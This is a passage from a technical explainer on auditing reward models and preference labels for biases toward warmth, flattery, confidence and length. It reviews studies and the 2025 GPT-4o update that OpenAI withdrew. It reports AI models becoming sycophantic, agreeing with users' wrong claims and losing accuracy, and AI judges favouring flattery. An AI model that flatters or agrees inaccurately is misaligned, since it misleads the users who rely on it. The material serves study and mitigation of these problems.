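An auditor who has the reward model can measure the effect of a warm tone directly, by comparing its scores for two responses that differ only in warmth. The comparison won't show why the scores differ, because tired annotators and rested annotators who enjoy a friendly answer could lead to the same scores.

### A test with paired responses

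The auditor collects a few hundred prompts like the ones users will write, with an ordinary response to each. A language model then rewrites every response to add one trait, such as warmth, confidence or flattery, and changes nothing else. For the coat question, the plain response might be "It will cost £51" and the warm one "What a lovely thing to treat yourself to! It will cost £51." The test has four steps:

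1. Score both responses with the reward model, and subtract to find the reward gap that the trait creates.
2. Ask annotators who have plenty of time to compare the same responses.
3. Check how often the preferred response in the training labels had more of the trait.
4. Measure whether the trained model shows more of the trait than the model it started from.

The comparison by unhurried annotators shows whether careful people share the reward model's preference. If they do, the collector may well want to keep that preference.

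It is hard to change a response's tone without altering its content. Rewriting "It will probably cost £51" as "It will cost £51" also changes the claim, so confidence is harder to isolate than warmth. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) told GPT-4o to make 3,667 responses warmer while preserving their exact meaning and accuracy, then compared a random 50 with the originals. An auditor with a few hundred pairs can check them all.

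The auditor should record the size of the score gap as well as which response scored higher. In the earlier worked case, the reward model scores the warmer of two equally good responses 0.40 higher, or 0.44 higher if one label in five comes from a busy annotator. The warmer response scores higher 100% of the time in both cases, so recording only the winner would miss the increase.

A change of 0.04 is also easy to miss. If the gap varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.5, 100 pairs give the average gap to within about 0.10, and getting within 0.02 takes about 2,400 pairs. Scoring the same pairs with both reward models reduces the number needed, because much of the variation between pairs then cancels.

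### Reward models that favour lists, length and jargon

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports a test of this kind for five traits: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each trait, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to add the trait, and then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites, rather than using the original answer, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

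Four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset, scored the pairs. They gave the higher score to the structured answer 89.5% of the time and to the longer one 60.1% of the time. Three people also judged each pair, and for vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs.

The reward models preferred the structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, but people chose it about as often, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. The differences were larger for length, where people preferred the longer answer just 33.7% of the time, and for jargon, which the reward models preferred in 47.5% of pairs and people in 20.9%. Two judges choosing independently at these jargon rates would disagree on 48.5% of pairs. The reward models were therefore no better than an unrelated judge at predicting when people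 would accept jargon.

Sycophancy is the closest of the five traits to warmth, which is not among them. People chose the agreeable answer about 50% of the time, and the reward models chose it about as often. Three language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75–85% of the time.

The researchers looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two responses was structured, the labels favoured it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. The researchers concluded that reward models may amplify small imbalances in the labels. On the rewritten pairs, the presence of a trait correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward model's choice and −0.12 with people's choices.

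Some of this amplification comes from turning scores into choices. A reward model that had learned only an exact 54.4% preference for jargon would choose the jargon every time. In ordinary responses, jargon also tends to come with expert content, which could explain why annotators slightly favoured it there but mostly rejected it when the content was the same. A reward model could learn this false cue even from annotators with enough time.

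The human judgements in this study are fairly close to the careful comparison an auditor wants. For four traits, the researchers hired people through the recruitment site Prolific, let each person judge at most three pairs per trait, and required a written reason. The researchers judged vagueness themselves. They did not vary or measure workload, and they had no record of it for the people who produced the training labels. The appendix gives the same instruction, to remove agreeable language, for taking out both sycophancy and structure. This is probably a copying error, but it gives anyone reusing the method a good reason to read the pairs first.

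### Traits in existing labels and models

Auditors can look for a trait in labels that already exist without rewriting anything. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, describe free software in which a language model reads each pair and decides which response shows more of a trait, such as confidence. The software then compares these decisions with people's preferences:

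$$\text{strength} = \frac{p-0.5}{0.5}\times q$$

Here q is the share of pairs in which neither side called a tie, and p is the share of those pairs in which people preferred the response with more of the trait. If q is 0.6 and p is 0.58 for confidence, the strength is 0.16 × 0.6, or about 0.10. A negative value means that people tended to choose the response with less of the trait.

Findeis and colleagues applied this to 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers. The strength was 0.17 for structured formatting, 0.16 for length, 0.10 for confidence and −0.05 for admitting limits or uncertainty. PRISM's annotators also favoured longer and more confident answers, but liked more polite and less casual language than Arena's voters did.

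The result for confidence fits the finding by Hosking and colleagues that people miss more errors in assertive answers, but doesn't confirm it. The language model also judged the preferred answers to be more factually correct (0.11), so voters may have chosen answers that were both confident and right. The model might also have judged confident answers to be more correct than they were, as people do. Findeis and colleagues describe their results as correlations.

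In another dataset, MultiPref, experts and non-experts judged the same 10,000 pairs. The preference for length measured 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert labels, 0.37 in both sets of non-expert labels, and 0.38 in labels from GPT-4 Turbo. If a collector replaced experts with non-experts halfway through a project, an auditor might mistake the stronger preference for length for a sign of fatigue. None of these comparisons included the annotators' hours or time limits.

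The same software can compare two models if a label that always selects the first model replaces people's preferences. Findeis and colleagues did this for two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, one that appeared on Chatbot Arena in 2025 and one released to the public. The Arena version had a strength of 0.97 for length and 0.95 for enthusiasm, so its responses were longer and more enthusiastic in nearly every pair. Such measurements can precisely describe a difference in character, but they don't explain how it arose.

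An auditor also can't tell from them whether the trait was appropriate. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), addressed this for agreement. The researchers had a language model rate how strongly each response validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved validation. They then took the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more validating and subtracted the share in which it was less validating.

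| Dataset | All pairs with a claim | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

In all three datasets, the most common result was that both responses were equally validating. Anthropic's annotators chose responses as if they had written the requests themselves, Arena's voters were real users, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think these roles may have affected what people chose. The examples also differed between datasets. Workload could have contributed to the differences in results too, but nobody recorded it, so this analysis could not detect its effect.

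### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing its sycophantic GPT-4o update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had wanted to improve the model's default personality but had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI said it had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

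For example, suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer one point below a frank one, and the click signal scores it one point above. The flattering answer loses by 0.6 points if clicks make up 20% of the total score, but wins by 0.2 if they make up 60%. OpenAI didn't publish the real weights.

OpenAI's standard pre-release tests showed no cause for concern, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. But the trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so it shared much of the new reward signal's bias. No test before release measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because of the trial users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

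Here, overall impressions were better evidence of the model's character than the statistics were, although a halo effect would be a problem in an accuracy label. An auditor should therefore ask a few people to talk to the trained model at length and describe its character, and should then write paired tests for whatever they notice.

Neither account mentions annotators' workload. The clicks came from ordinary users, who could ignore the buttons. The episode makes it plausible that feedback can change a model's character within a single update, but it is not evidence that fatigue or time pressure contributed.

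### The cost of warmth in accuracy

If busy annotators' labels made a model warmer, it might also give kinds of wrong answer that the annotators had not preferred. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on their warm rewrites and asked them questions with known answers. The warm models' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average than the original models'. The increase was 8.6 points for medical questions and 4.9 for trivia. It was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 when the user suggested a wrong answer.

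To check whether any fine-tuning would have the same effect, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Their error rates changed by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models also wrote shorter responses, but length accounted for little of the difference.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this explanation. They used 15,870 conversations from the same source, about ten times as many, and also trained models on the original wording. This often did as much harm as training on the warm version. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 74% to 65% with either version. The researchers attribute the harm to the mismatch between the long chats used in training and the short factual questions used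 in testing.

Their results still leave some role for warmth. On trivia, two of the three models lost 4 more points with the warm version than with the original wording. Shi and colleagues also trained the models on a smaller dataset matched to the test tasks, once with a warm tone throughout and once with a tone suited to each task. On a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, all three scored lower after the warm training than before it or after the training with varied tones.

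The two teams' control results may differ partly because of model size. Ibrahim and colleagues trained cold versions only of their larger models, while two of the three models that Shi and colleagues used have 8 billion parameters. Small models may lose more ability during fine-tuning. Anyone who finds a warm model inaccurate should compare it with one trained on the same data in its original tone.

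Neither team trained on preference labels in these experiments, so there was no labelling workload to measure. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, as one possible cause, that people who reward warmth over correctness may have taught models to link warmth with inaccuracy. Their experiments support the narrower claim that making a model warmer can change what it gets right.

### Other reasons for a favoured trait

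A reward can favour an odd trait even when no annotator is tired. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. A reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality scored the outputs that mentioned them higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

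That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also grew in responses that didn't use the personality, and OpenAI found many examples in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. The company thinks that reusing model-written responses as training data reinforced the habit. OpenAI could trace the cause because it could examine each reward signal separately. An outsider who saw only the finished model might have attributed the habit to annotators who liked whimsical responses.

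AI judges can introduce a trait too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness, and asked Claude Opus to write scoring instructions for each. The instructions for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model with each set of instructions, and again with instructions that favoured the opposite value. Models trained to favour the original values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained to favour the opposites. When the researchers chose values at random, the differences went in both directions.

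Some of a model's apparent character comes from its prompt. Across 14 models, adding a one-paragraph user profile before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average. An auditor who tests a chatbot with its memory switched on could mistake this increase for an effect of training.

| Possible cause | Comparison that would help |
|---|---|
| Deliberate design | Score the pairs with each reward signal separately |
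| Annotators' stable tastes | Compare labels from the same person under light and heavy workloads |
| Mix of prompts | Compare similar prompts, with the same share of valid claims |
| Model-written training data | Train again without it |
| Instructions to AI judges | Train again with different instructions |
| Memory or a system prompt | Test the model with and without it |

To look for an effect of workload, an auditor could train one reward model on labels that annotators gave early in their sessions and another on labels that the same people gave late. The two sets of labels should be the same size and compare responses from the same models, and annotators should see the prompts in random order. The auditor would then use both reward models to score pairs of responses that differ only in warmth and pairs that differ only in accuracy.

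The ratio of the warmth gap to the accuracy gap would be higher for the late labels if annotators had come to rely more on character relative to accuracy, but not if they had only become noisier. Reward models trained on the same labels can differ by chance, so the auditor should train several on each set. No published audit seems to have made this comparison. It would require timestamps and enough labels to train a reward model on half of them. Even then, a difference between early and late labels could come from practice or boredom as well as fatigue.

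### How much human labels still matter in 2026

A shift in human labels matters less if developers train mostly on other signals. An AI judge can score responses against written principles, and a program can reward mathematical answers that match the known solution or code that passes its tests. OpenAI's May 2025 account lists rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety, following the company's published rules for model behaviour, and producing responses that users like. Its 2026 account adds a reward for a particular personality. Neither account states how much weight human preferences receive.

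Products also differ in whether people or models judge the comparisons. Nie and colleagues reported in 2026 that Meta's social chat models still used trained annotators' comparisons as their main reward, whereas GPT-4o rated the new comparisons used to train Tülu 3. An estimate for one company or product is therefore a poor guide to another.

Combining human labels with other reward signals dilutes the effect. If human labels supplied 30% of the reward and the other signals ignored tone, the odds of the warmer, worse response in the earlier calculation would rise by a factor of about 1.55 instead of 4.3. If another signal checked facts reliably, the response would also lose reward for its error.

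This protection is weakest for questions of manner. A program can check whether £51 is the right price, but not whether a reply takes the right tone with someone who is panicking. Human labels probably have the most influence on prompts like the second, where annotators' impressions of character can also most affect the choice. AI judges don't get tired, but those in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* preferred sycophantic answers more often than people did, so replacing annotators with AI judges could make flattery more common.

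Human preferences can also affect which model a company releases. OpenAI compares candidate models by users' clicks, patterns of use and choices between responses. It released the GPT-4o update because users in such a trial liked it, despite the testers' doubts. A developer that used no human labels in training could still select the more ingratiating of two finished models this way.

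## Correcting for impressions and workload in training

Once annotators have finished, a team can no longer change their schedules or tell them that someone will review their work. It can still discard some labels, give others less weight, adjust the reward model, or pay for new labels. Each remedy requires particular records, which many datasets lack.

| Remedy | What the team needs | What it assumes |
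|---|---|---|
| Count a choice for less if a judge model suspects bias | A judge model and some items with known answers | The judge can recognise the bias from the text and the choice |
| Filter out inconsistent annotators | Annotator IDs and repeated items | People who contradict themselves give worse labels |
| Weight by response time | A time for each comparison | A quick choice means a strong preference |
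| Model each annotator | Annotator IDs and several labels per pair | Each pair has one true answer, and annotators err independently |
| Add workload to the reward model | Time limits or hours worked | Light and heavy workloads covered similar pairs |
| Control for tone | A tone score for each response | The team knows how much tone should count |
| Relabel a sample | The original responses and money for annotators | Good conditions produce the labels the team wants |
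| Combine human and AI curation | Carefully checked human labels and AI judges | The checked labels are sound |

### Giving suspect choices a lower beta

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, proposed a remedy that needs no information about the annotators. It uses a version of the Bradley-Terry model with a rationality parameter, β:

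$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(r_A-r_B)}}$$

At β = 1 this is the ordinary formula, and at β = 0 every choice is a coin toss. (Shapira and colleagues used the same letter for optimisation pressure, which is unrelated.) Developers normally use one β for all labels. Horter and colleagues calculated one for each choice:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}}$$

D is a judge model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that a bias influenced the choice. The threshold θ is the value of D at which β is 0.5, and k controls how sharply β falls as D passes θ. On the larger of the two datasets, k was 30 and θ was 0.40, so a choice with D = 0.3 got a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 got 0.05.

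The researchers simulated the preference labels and used no annotators. Their questions trigger textbook biases, such as the conjunction fallacy, in which people think a woman is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. The BRU dataset has 205 questions covering eight biases, and the CogBias dataset has about 29,000 covering 29. For each question, the researchers paired an unbiased answer with a biased one, and they marked the biased answers as preferred three times as often as the unbiased ones. ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking judged the choices in BRU, and the much smaller Mistral-7B-Instruct judged those in CogBias.

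Training with the variable β raised the policy's share of unbiased answers on the CogBias test questions from 42.4% to 67.6%. A policy trained with β fixed at 1 gave the unbiased answer only 1.8% of the time. On BRU, the share was 49.2% with the variable β and 9–10% with the fixed one. Other fixed values and random values did about as badly as β = 1. The BRU test set had only 21 questions, and the improvement over the untrained model on it was not statistically significant.

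The method also helped with other proportions of biased labels. On CogBias, the policy gave the unbiased answer 82.7% of the time when half the labels were biased, and 53.5% when biased labels outnumbered unbiased ones five to one. The policy's score on TruthfulQA barely changed, so the training doesn't seem to have damaged its general knowledge.

These results depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. The researchers used 20 annotated examples of each bias to reverse the scores of the judge, Mistral, where it was consistently wrong. After this correction, Mistral identified the more biased choice in 82.2% of CogBias pairs. For the 21 biases on which it was more than 85% accurate, the variable β improved the policy's accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with the fixed β. For the four on which it was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most 1 point. The researchers did not compare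 their method with training directly on the judge's own choices, so it is unclear how much the human labels would contribute.

A judge would find the influence of character impressions harder to detect than the conjunction fallacy, where one answer is provably wrong. When an annotator picks a warmer reply, the judge can't tell whether the annotator preferred its tone or its advice. A judge that flagged every choice of a warm reply would also discount annotators who had good reasons. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but say they reinterpret choices only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. Nobody has comparable evidence about when preferring a warm reply is a mistake.

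### When a lower beta changes the result

A little algebra shows why the fixed values failed. Let g be the unbiased answer's score minus the biased answer's. With three labels for the biased answer and one for the unbiased answer, training minimises:

$$-\log\sigma(\beta_u g) - 3\log\sigma(-\beta_b g)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, β_u applies to the unbiased choice and β_b to the biased ones. The expression's slope at g = 0 is (3β_b − β_u)/2, and its single minimum lies at a positive g only if that slope is negative. The reward model therefore scores the unbiased answer higher only if β_b is less than one-third of β_u. With β_u at 1, a β_b of 0.5 still leaves the unbiased answer 0.58 behind, while a β_b of 0.2 puts it 0.74 ahead.

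A judge that gives the biased choices only slightly higher bias scores may not change which answer wins. With the CogBias settings, bias scores of 0.42 and 0.38 give β values of 0.35 and 0.65. The lower β is more than half the higher one, so the biased answer still wins when its labels outnumber the others three to one.

If every label on a pair gets the same lower β, the fitted reward gap grows, because it must equal the log-odds of the observed choices divided by β. For a 75% preference, the gap is 1.10 at β = 1 and 2.20 at β = 0.5. If unreliable annotators still choose a response 75% of the time, the reasoning goes, it must be much better than the alternative. This is reasonable when annotators are merely erratic, but if they share a liking for warmth, halving β doubles the reward for warmth.

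Training usually stops before reaching an exact fit, and a lower β also weakens each label's initial effect, so the gap may not double in practice. But Horter and colleagues' results suggest that a shared β doesn't help. When they based β only on the question, so that biased and unbiased choices got the same value, the policy gave the unbiased answer 9.4% of the time on BRU, compared with 9.9% when β was fixed at 1.

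A team that wants a tired annotator's labels to count for less should instead multiply those labels' loss by a weight, such as one-half. If every label on a pair gets that weight, the best gap for the pair stays at 1.10, but the pair has less influence on the reward model.

### Filtering, weighting and modelling annotators

*Filtering by consistency.* *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests scoring each annotator on several kinds of consistency, including over time and when the order or framing of a question changes. The overall score could be the average or the minimum, so an annotator with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 would get either 0.75 or 0.3. A team could then give less weight to low-scoring annotators or remove them. However, someone who always chooses the warmer response would pass every check. Filtering can also change whose opinions the data represent, as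 it did with the harm ratings in PluriHarms.

Two papers treat annotators' carelessness as random. In *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), an annotator considers each pair carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) represents an annotator's commitment with a number that works like β, so less committed annotators give noisier labels. Neither paper describes an annotator who relies more on impressions of the model's character under pressure.

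Correcting for the wrong kind of error can make the labels worse. If an annotator flips a coin on a fraction 1 − η of pairs, one can recover the careful win rate from the observed rate p:

$$p_{\text{careful}} = \frac{p-(1-\eta)/2}{\eta}$$

In the two-weight model, unhurried annotators choose the warmer of two equally good responses 59.9% of the time. If one label in five comes from a busy annotator, the observed rate is 60.8%. A team that mistook the busy annotators' labels for coin flips would set η to 0.8 and adjust the rate to 63.5%, which is further from the unhurried rate than the uncorrected 60.8%.

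*Estimating each annotator's errors.* Huang, Zong and colleagues estimated how often each annotator chose correctly, chose wrongly or called a tie (*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, 2026). The true preferences are unknown, so their method guesses them, estimates each annotator's errors from that guess, revises the guess, and repeats until the estimates settle. It then drops the pairs it classifies as ties and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree.

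They tested the method on MultiPref, which has labels from 227 annotators. For a Llama 3 model trained with direct preference optimisation, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Dropping only the labels annotators were least confident about gave 45.2%. But the corresponding win rate for a Qwen model fell from 78.2% to 77.1%, and the method's reliability estimates were unstable for annotators with few labels.

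This approach is weakest when annotators share a bias. Suppose three annotators who are each right 70% of the time choose a charming wrong answer, and one who is right 90% of the time chooses the correct one. If their errors were independent and both answers were equally likely to be correct beforehand, the odds would favour the charming answer by (0.7/0.3)³ to 0.9/0.1, or 12.7 to 9. But if the same charm misled all three, their agreement is much weaker evidence than three independent judgements. Over many such pairs, the method would also rate the careful annotator as unreliable for disagreeing with the others.

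*Weighting by response time.* People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses this relationship and reports better results on image comparisons than learning from choices alone. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) argues that response times can also help recover a group's average preference without identifying its members, but notes that standard preference datasets for language models don't yet record response times.

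The evidence on text is less encouraging. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) used response times from MultiPref to rank preferences by strength, comparing times only within the same annotator. The resulting reward model did poorly. Ranking pairs by how much their four annotators agreed worked better, raising the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the response times were uninformative because MultiPref annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices.

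Time pressure is another reason for caution about treating quick choices as strong preferences. Under a short time limit, every choice is quick, so an annotator who picks the friendlier response at a glance would appear to have a strong preference. The weighting would then give the most influence to the labels a team has most reason to doubt. Agreement among annotators has a similar weakness when they share a bias.

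### Adding workload to the reward model

If a team knows the workload behind each label, it can estimate the effect of workload and then remove it. The reward model would give each response two numbers, s and t, and training would fit:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = (s_A-s_B) + h\,(t_A-t_B)$$

Here h is 0 for a light workload and 1 for a heavy one. The score s represents what unhurried annotators prefer, and t represents how a heavy workload changes it. Only s would be used to train the policy. In the earlier example, s would be Q + 0.4C and t would be −0.5Q + 0.2C, since busy annotators give quality a weight of 0.5 and character a weight of 0.6.

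No published reward model seems to correct for both annotators' impressions of a model's character and their workload. The nearest work, reviewed in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), lets β, which sets how noisy the labels are, vary with the type of context or with annotators' characteristics. A β that varied with workload could represent busy annotators as noisier, but not as relying more on their impressions of the model's character.

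The method fails if workload and content are closely correlated. If every long response came with a tight deadline, the model couldn't separate annotators' dislike of long responses from the effect of hurry. The method also needs many labels from both workload conditions to estimate t well.

A team with workload records may do better to drop the labels from the busiest sessions. If those sessions produced a fifth of the labels, the team keeps 80% of its data and removes the shift without further work. This would be a poor choice if those sessions contained most of the medical questions, or all the labels in one language.

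### Controlling for tone

Without workload records, a team can still measure each response's tone and try to remove its influence. One way is to add a tone score, T, to the model of annotators' choices:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = (r_A-r_B) + c\,(T_A-T_B)$$

The policy then trains only on r. Alternatively, the team can change the training pairs. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) added features such as flattery or an assertive tone to rejected responses, and trained AI judges and reward models to keep rejecting those responses. This reduced the judges' biases while largely preserving their general ability. However, if the team adds warmth only to rejected responses, a reward model may learn that warmth is a sign of a bad answer. Adding it to some preferred responses too would reduce that risk.

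Controlling for tone removes a real preference when careful annotators also want that tone. In the worked example, the reward model gives warmth a weight of about 0.44, and unhurried annotators give it 0.40. Setting the weight to zero would remove the unhurried annotators' preference as well as the roughly 0.04 added by workload. That suits a team that wants labels to reflect only accuracy. A team that also values warmth should remove only the excess, which it can't estimate without labels from unhurried annotators.

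Tone can also correlate with the quality of the content. Kind replies to anxious users, for example, may also give more realistic advice. In that case c would include some of the value of the advice, and training would reward the policy less for giving it. A test with paired responses would reveal this mistake.

A very small human study won't establish how much weight a style should get. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two annotators compared 30 pairs of responses with and without markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time, with a margin of error of about 13 points, so people might have no preference for formatting or a fairly strong one. Four of the five AI judges in the study showed a stronger preference for it than these annotators did.

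### Relabelling under good conditions

Relabelling a sample gives a team direct evidence of what its annotators would have chosen with enough time, and workload records make this much cheaper. Suppose the team relabels 200 pairs from busy sessions in which one response was warmer but worse. At $1.50 each, the labels cost $300 and let the team estimate the change in the warmer response's win rate to within about 10 percentage points, which is enough to detect the 17-point change in the worked example. Without the records, the team would have to sample from the whole dataset, where the change is only 3.4 points. Estimating that to within 2 points would take about 5,000 labels and cost $7,500.

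Relabelling may achieve little if conditions have not improved. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had the same annotators check three similar sets of preference pairs under different conditions, then trained a reward model on each. The starting reward model had an average benchmark score of 71.0.

| What the annotators had | Reward model's score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
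| Also notes on the task and on what a good response needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a detailed procedure | 74.2 |

Models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points before this test, so the first gain of 0.4 may be due to chance. Liu and colleagues varied information and tools, not workload, but their result still supports giving annotators a way to check facts when relabelling, since extra time is of limited use if they can't look anything up.

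### Combining human and AI curation

The same project used a small amount of careful human work to help AI judges label a much larger dataset. Annotators checked a set of pairs under the full procedure. AI judges then labelled other pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. The team trained a reward model on the AI labels, tested it on the human ones, and looked for more pairs like those it got wrong. After eight rounds, the team used the resulting models to filter public preference data automatically and kept 26 million of 40 million pairs.

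In a test of the first round, curation by AI judges alone raised the reward model's score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the AI judges similar human-checked examples improved their curation by 0.9 points, so a modest number of carefully checked human labels can make AI labels more useful.

This also gives the human-checked set a lot of influence. If its annotators were tired and favoured confident answers, the AI judges would use their choices as examples. The automatic filter would then favour labels that agreed with a reward model trained on the same choices. A team using this method should give its best working conditions to the people who produce the checked set.

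### Whether AI judges share human tastes

An AI judge that is given each pair in a fresh prompt avoids both carryover and fatigue, but it may have learned the preferences of the people whose labels trained it. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) states in its literature review that judges trained on human evaluations inevitably inherit their biases, though this is not an experimental result. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), earlier research found that fake references and rich formatting sway both people and AI judges. Such shared preferences are consistent with inheritance, but models could also acquire them from ordinary text or from other models' labels.

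Zhou and colleagues measured some tastes that are close to impressions of character. They had a language model edit pairs that people had labelled, removing a feature such as assertiveness from the better response and adding it to the worse one. They discarded any pair in which the edits seemed to have changed which response was actually better. The table gives the percentage of a judge's initially correct choices that became wrong after the edits.

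| Judge | Assertive wording | Flattery or agreement | Upbeat wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3% | 39.7% | 22.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| Prometheus 7B, fine-tuned for judging | 68.4% | 45.4% | 51.4% |
| Older Skywork reward model (Llama, 8B) | 21.6% | 13.6% | 14.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama, 8B) | 6.3% | 13.7% | 4.7% |

Skywork-Reward-V2 was much less sensitive than its predecessor to assertive and upbeat wording, but no less sensitive to flattery. Better curation may therefore reduce sensitivity to some tones but not others. The rewriting can also flip close choices at random, so not every changed choice reflects sensitivity to tone. Across all the tests, Skywork-Reward-V2 changed 288 correct choices to wrong ones and 243 wrong choices to correct ones. These judges are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

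AI judges also differ in their priorities. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 AI judges compare about 50,000 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 separate qualities. Even when 19 of the judges preferred different responses, they agreed 85.9% of the time on which one had more of a given quality. They differed in how much weight they gave each quality, and Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave empathy more weight than correctness. Replacing annotators with one AI judge therefore applies that judge's priorities to every label, and its errors won't average out.

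A few hundred labels from unhurried annotators might be enough to correct a judge that gives too much weight to warmth. Cao and colleagues kept their judges' assessments of each quality but learned new weights from reference labels, which raised average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. On the three datasets where they varied the number of labels, most of the gain came from the first 128–256.

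However, changing the weights can't remove a halo effect from the judge's accuracy ratings, and giving those ratings more weight would increase its influence. Factual accuracy is also the quality that most needs a separate check, because agreement on it was only 64.2% when judges preferred different responses.

### What to do with a fixed budget

Suppose a team has $5,000, enough for about 3,300 comparisons at $1.50 each. It should probably proceed in this order:

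1. **Relabel a small sample.** For $600, unhurried annotators can relabel 200 pairs from heavy workloads and 200 from light ones, without seeing the original choices. The light-workload pairs show how much annotators disagree anyway. If the heavy-workload labels differ no more than that, the team should leave the dataset alone, since any effect is probably too small for it to correct reliably.
2. **Drop or replace the doubtful labels.** A sample of this size can't show whether busy annotators were noisier or relied more on character, which could take over 1,600 labels per group. Dropping their labels works in either case. The team can spend most of the remaining money on relabelling prompts that would otherwise disappear, starting with pairs whose reward scores are close, because small shifts matter most there.
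3. **Use the new labels to guide an AI judge.** This is the best option if the team has no workload records or too many doubtful labels to replace. The relabelled pairs can serve as examples in the judge's prompt or as data for reweighting its opinions, but the team should keep some back to test it.
4. **Adjust for tone or model the annotators.** These methods cost little to run but can make the labels worse if their assumptions are wrong. The team should remove only as much of the preference for warmth as the relabelled pairs show to be excess, and should model individual annotators only if most pairs have several labels.
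5. **Lower β for suspect choices.** So far this has worked on simulated labels for questions with known answers. When a team knows the right answer, it can usually just correct the label.
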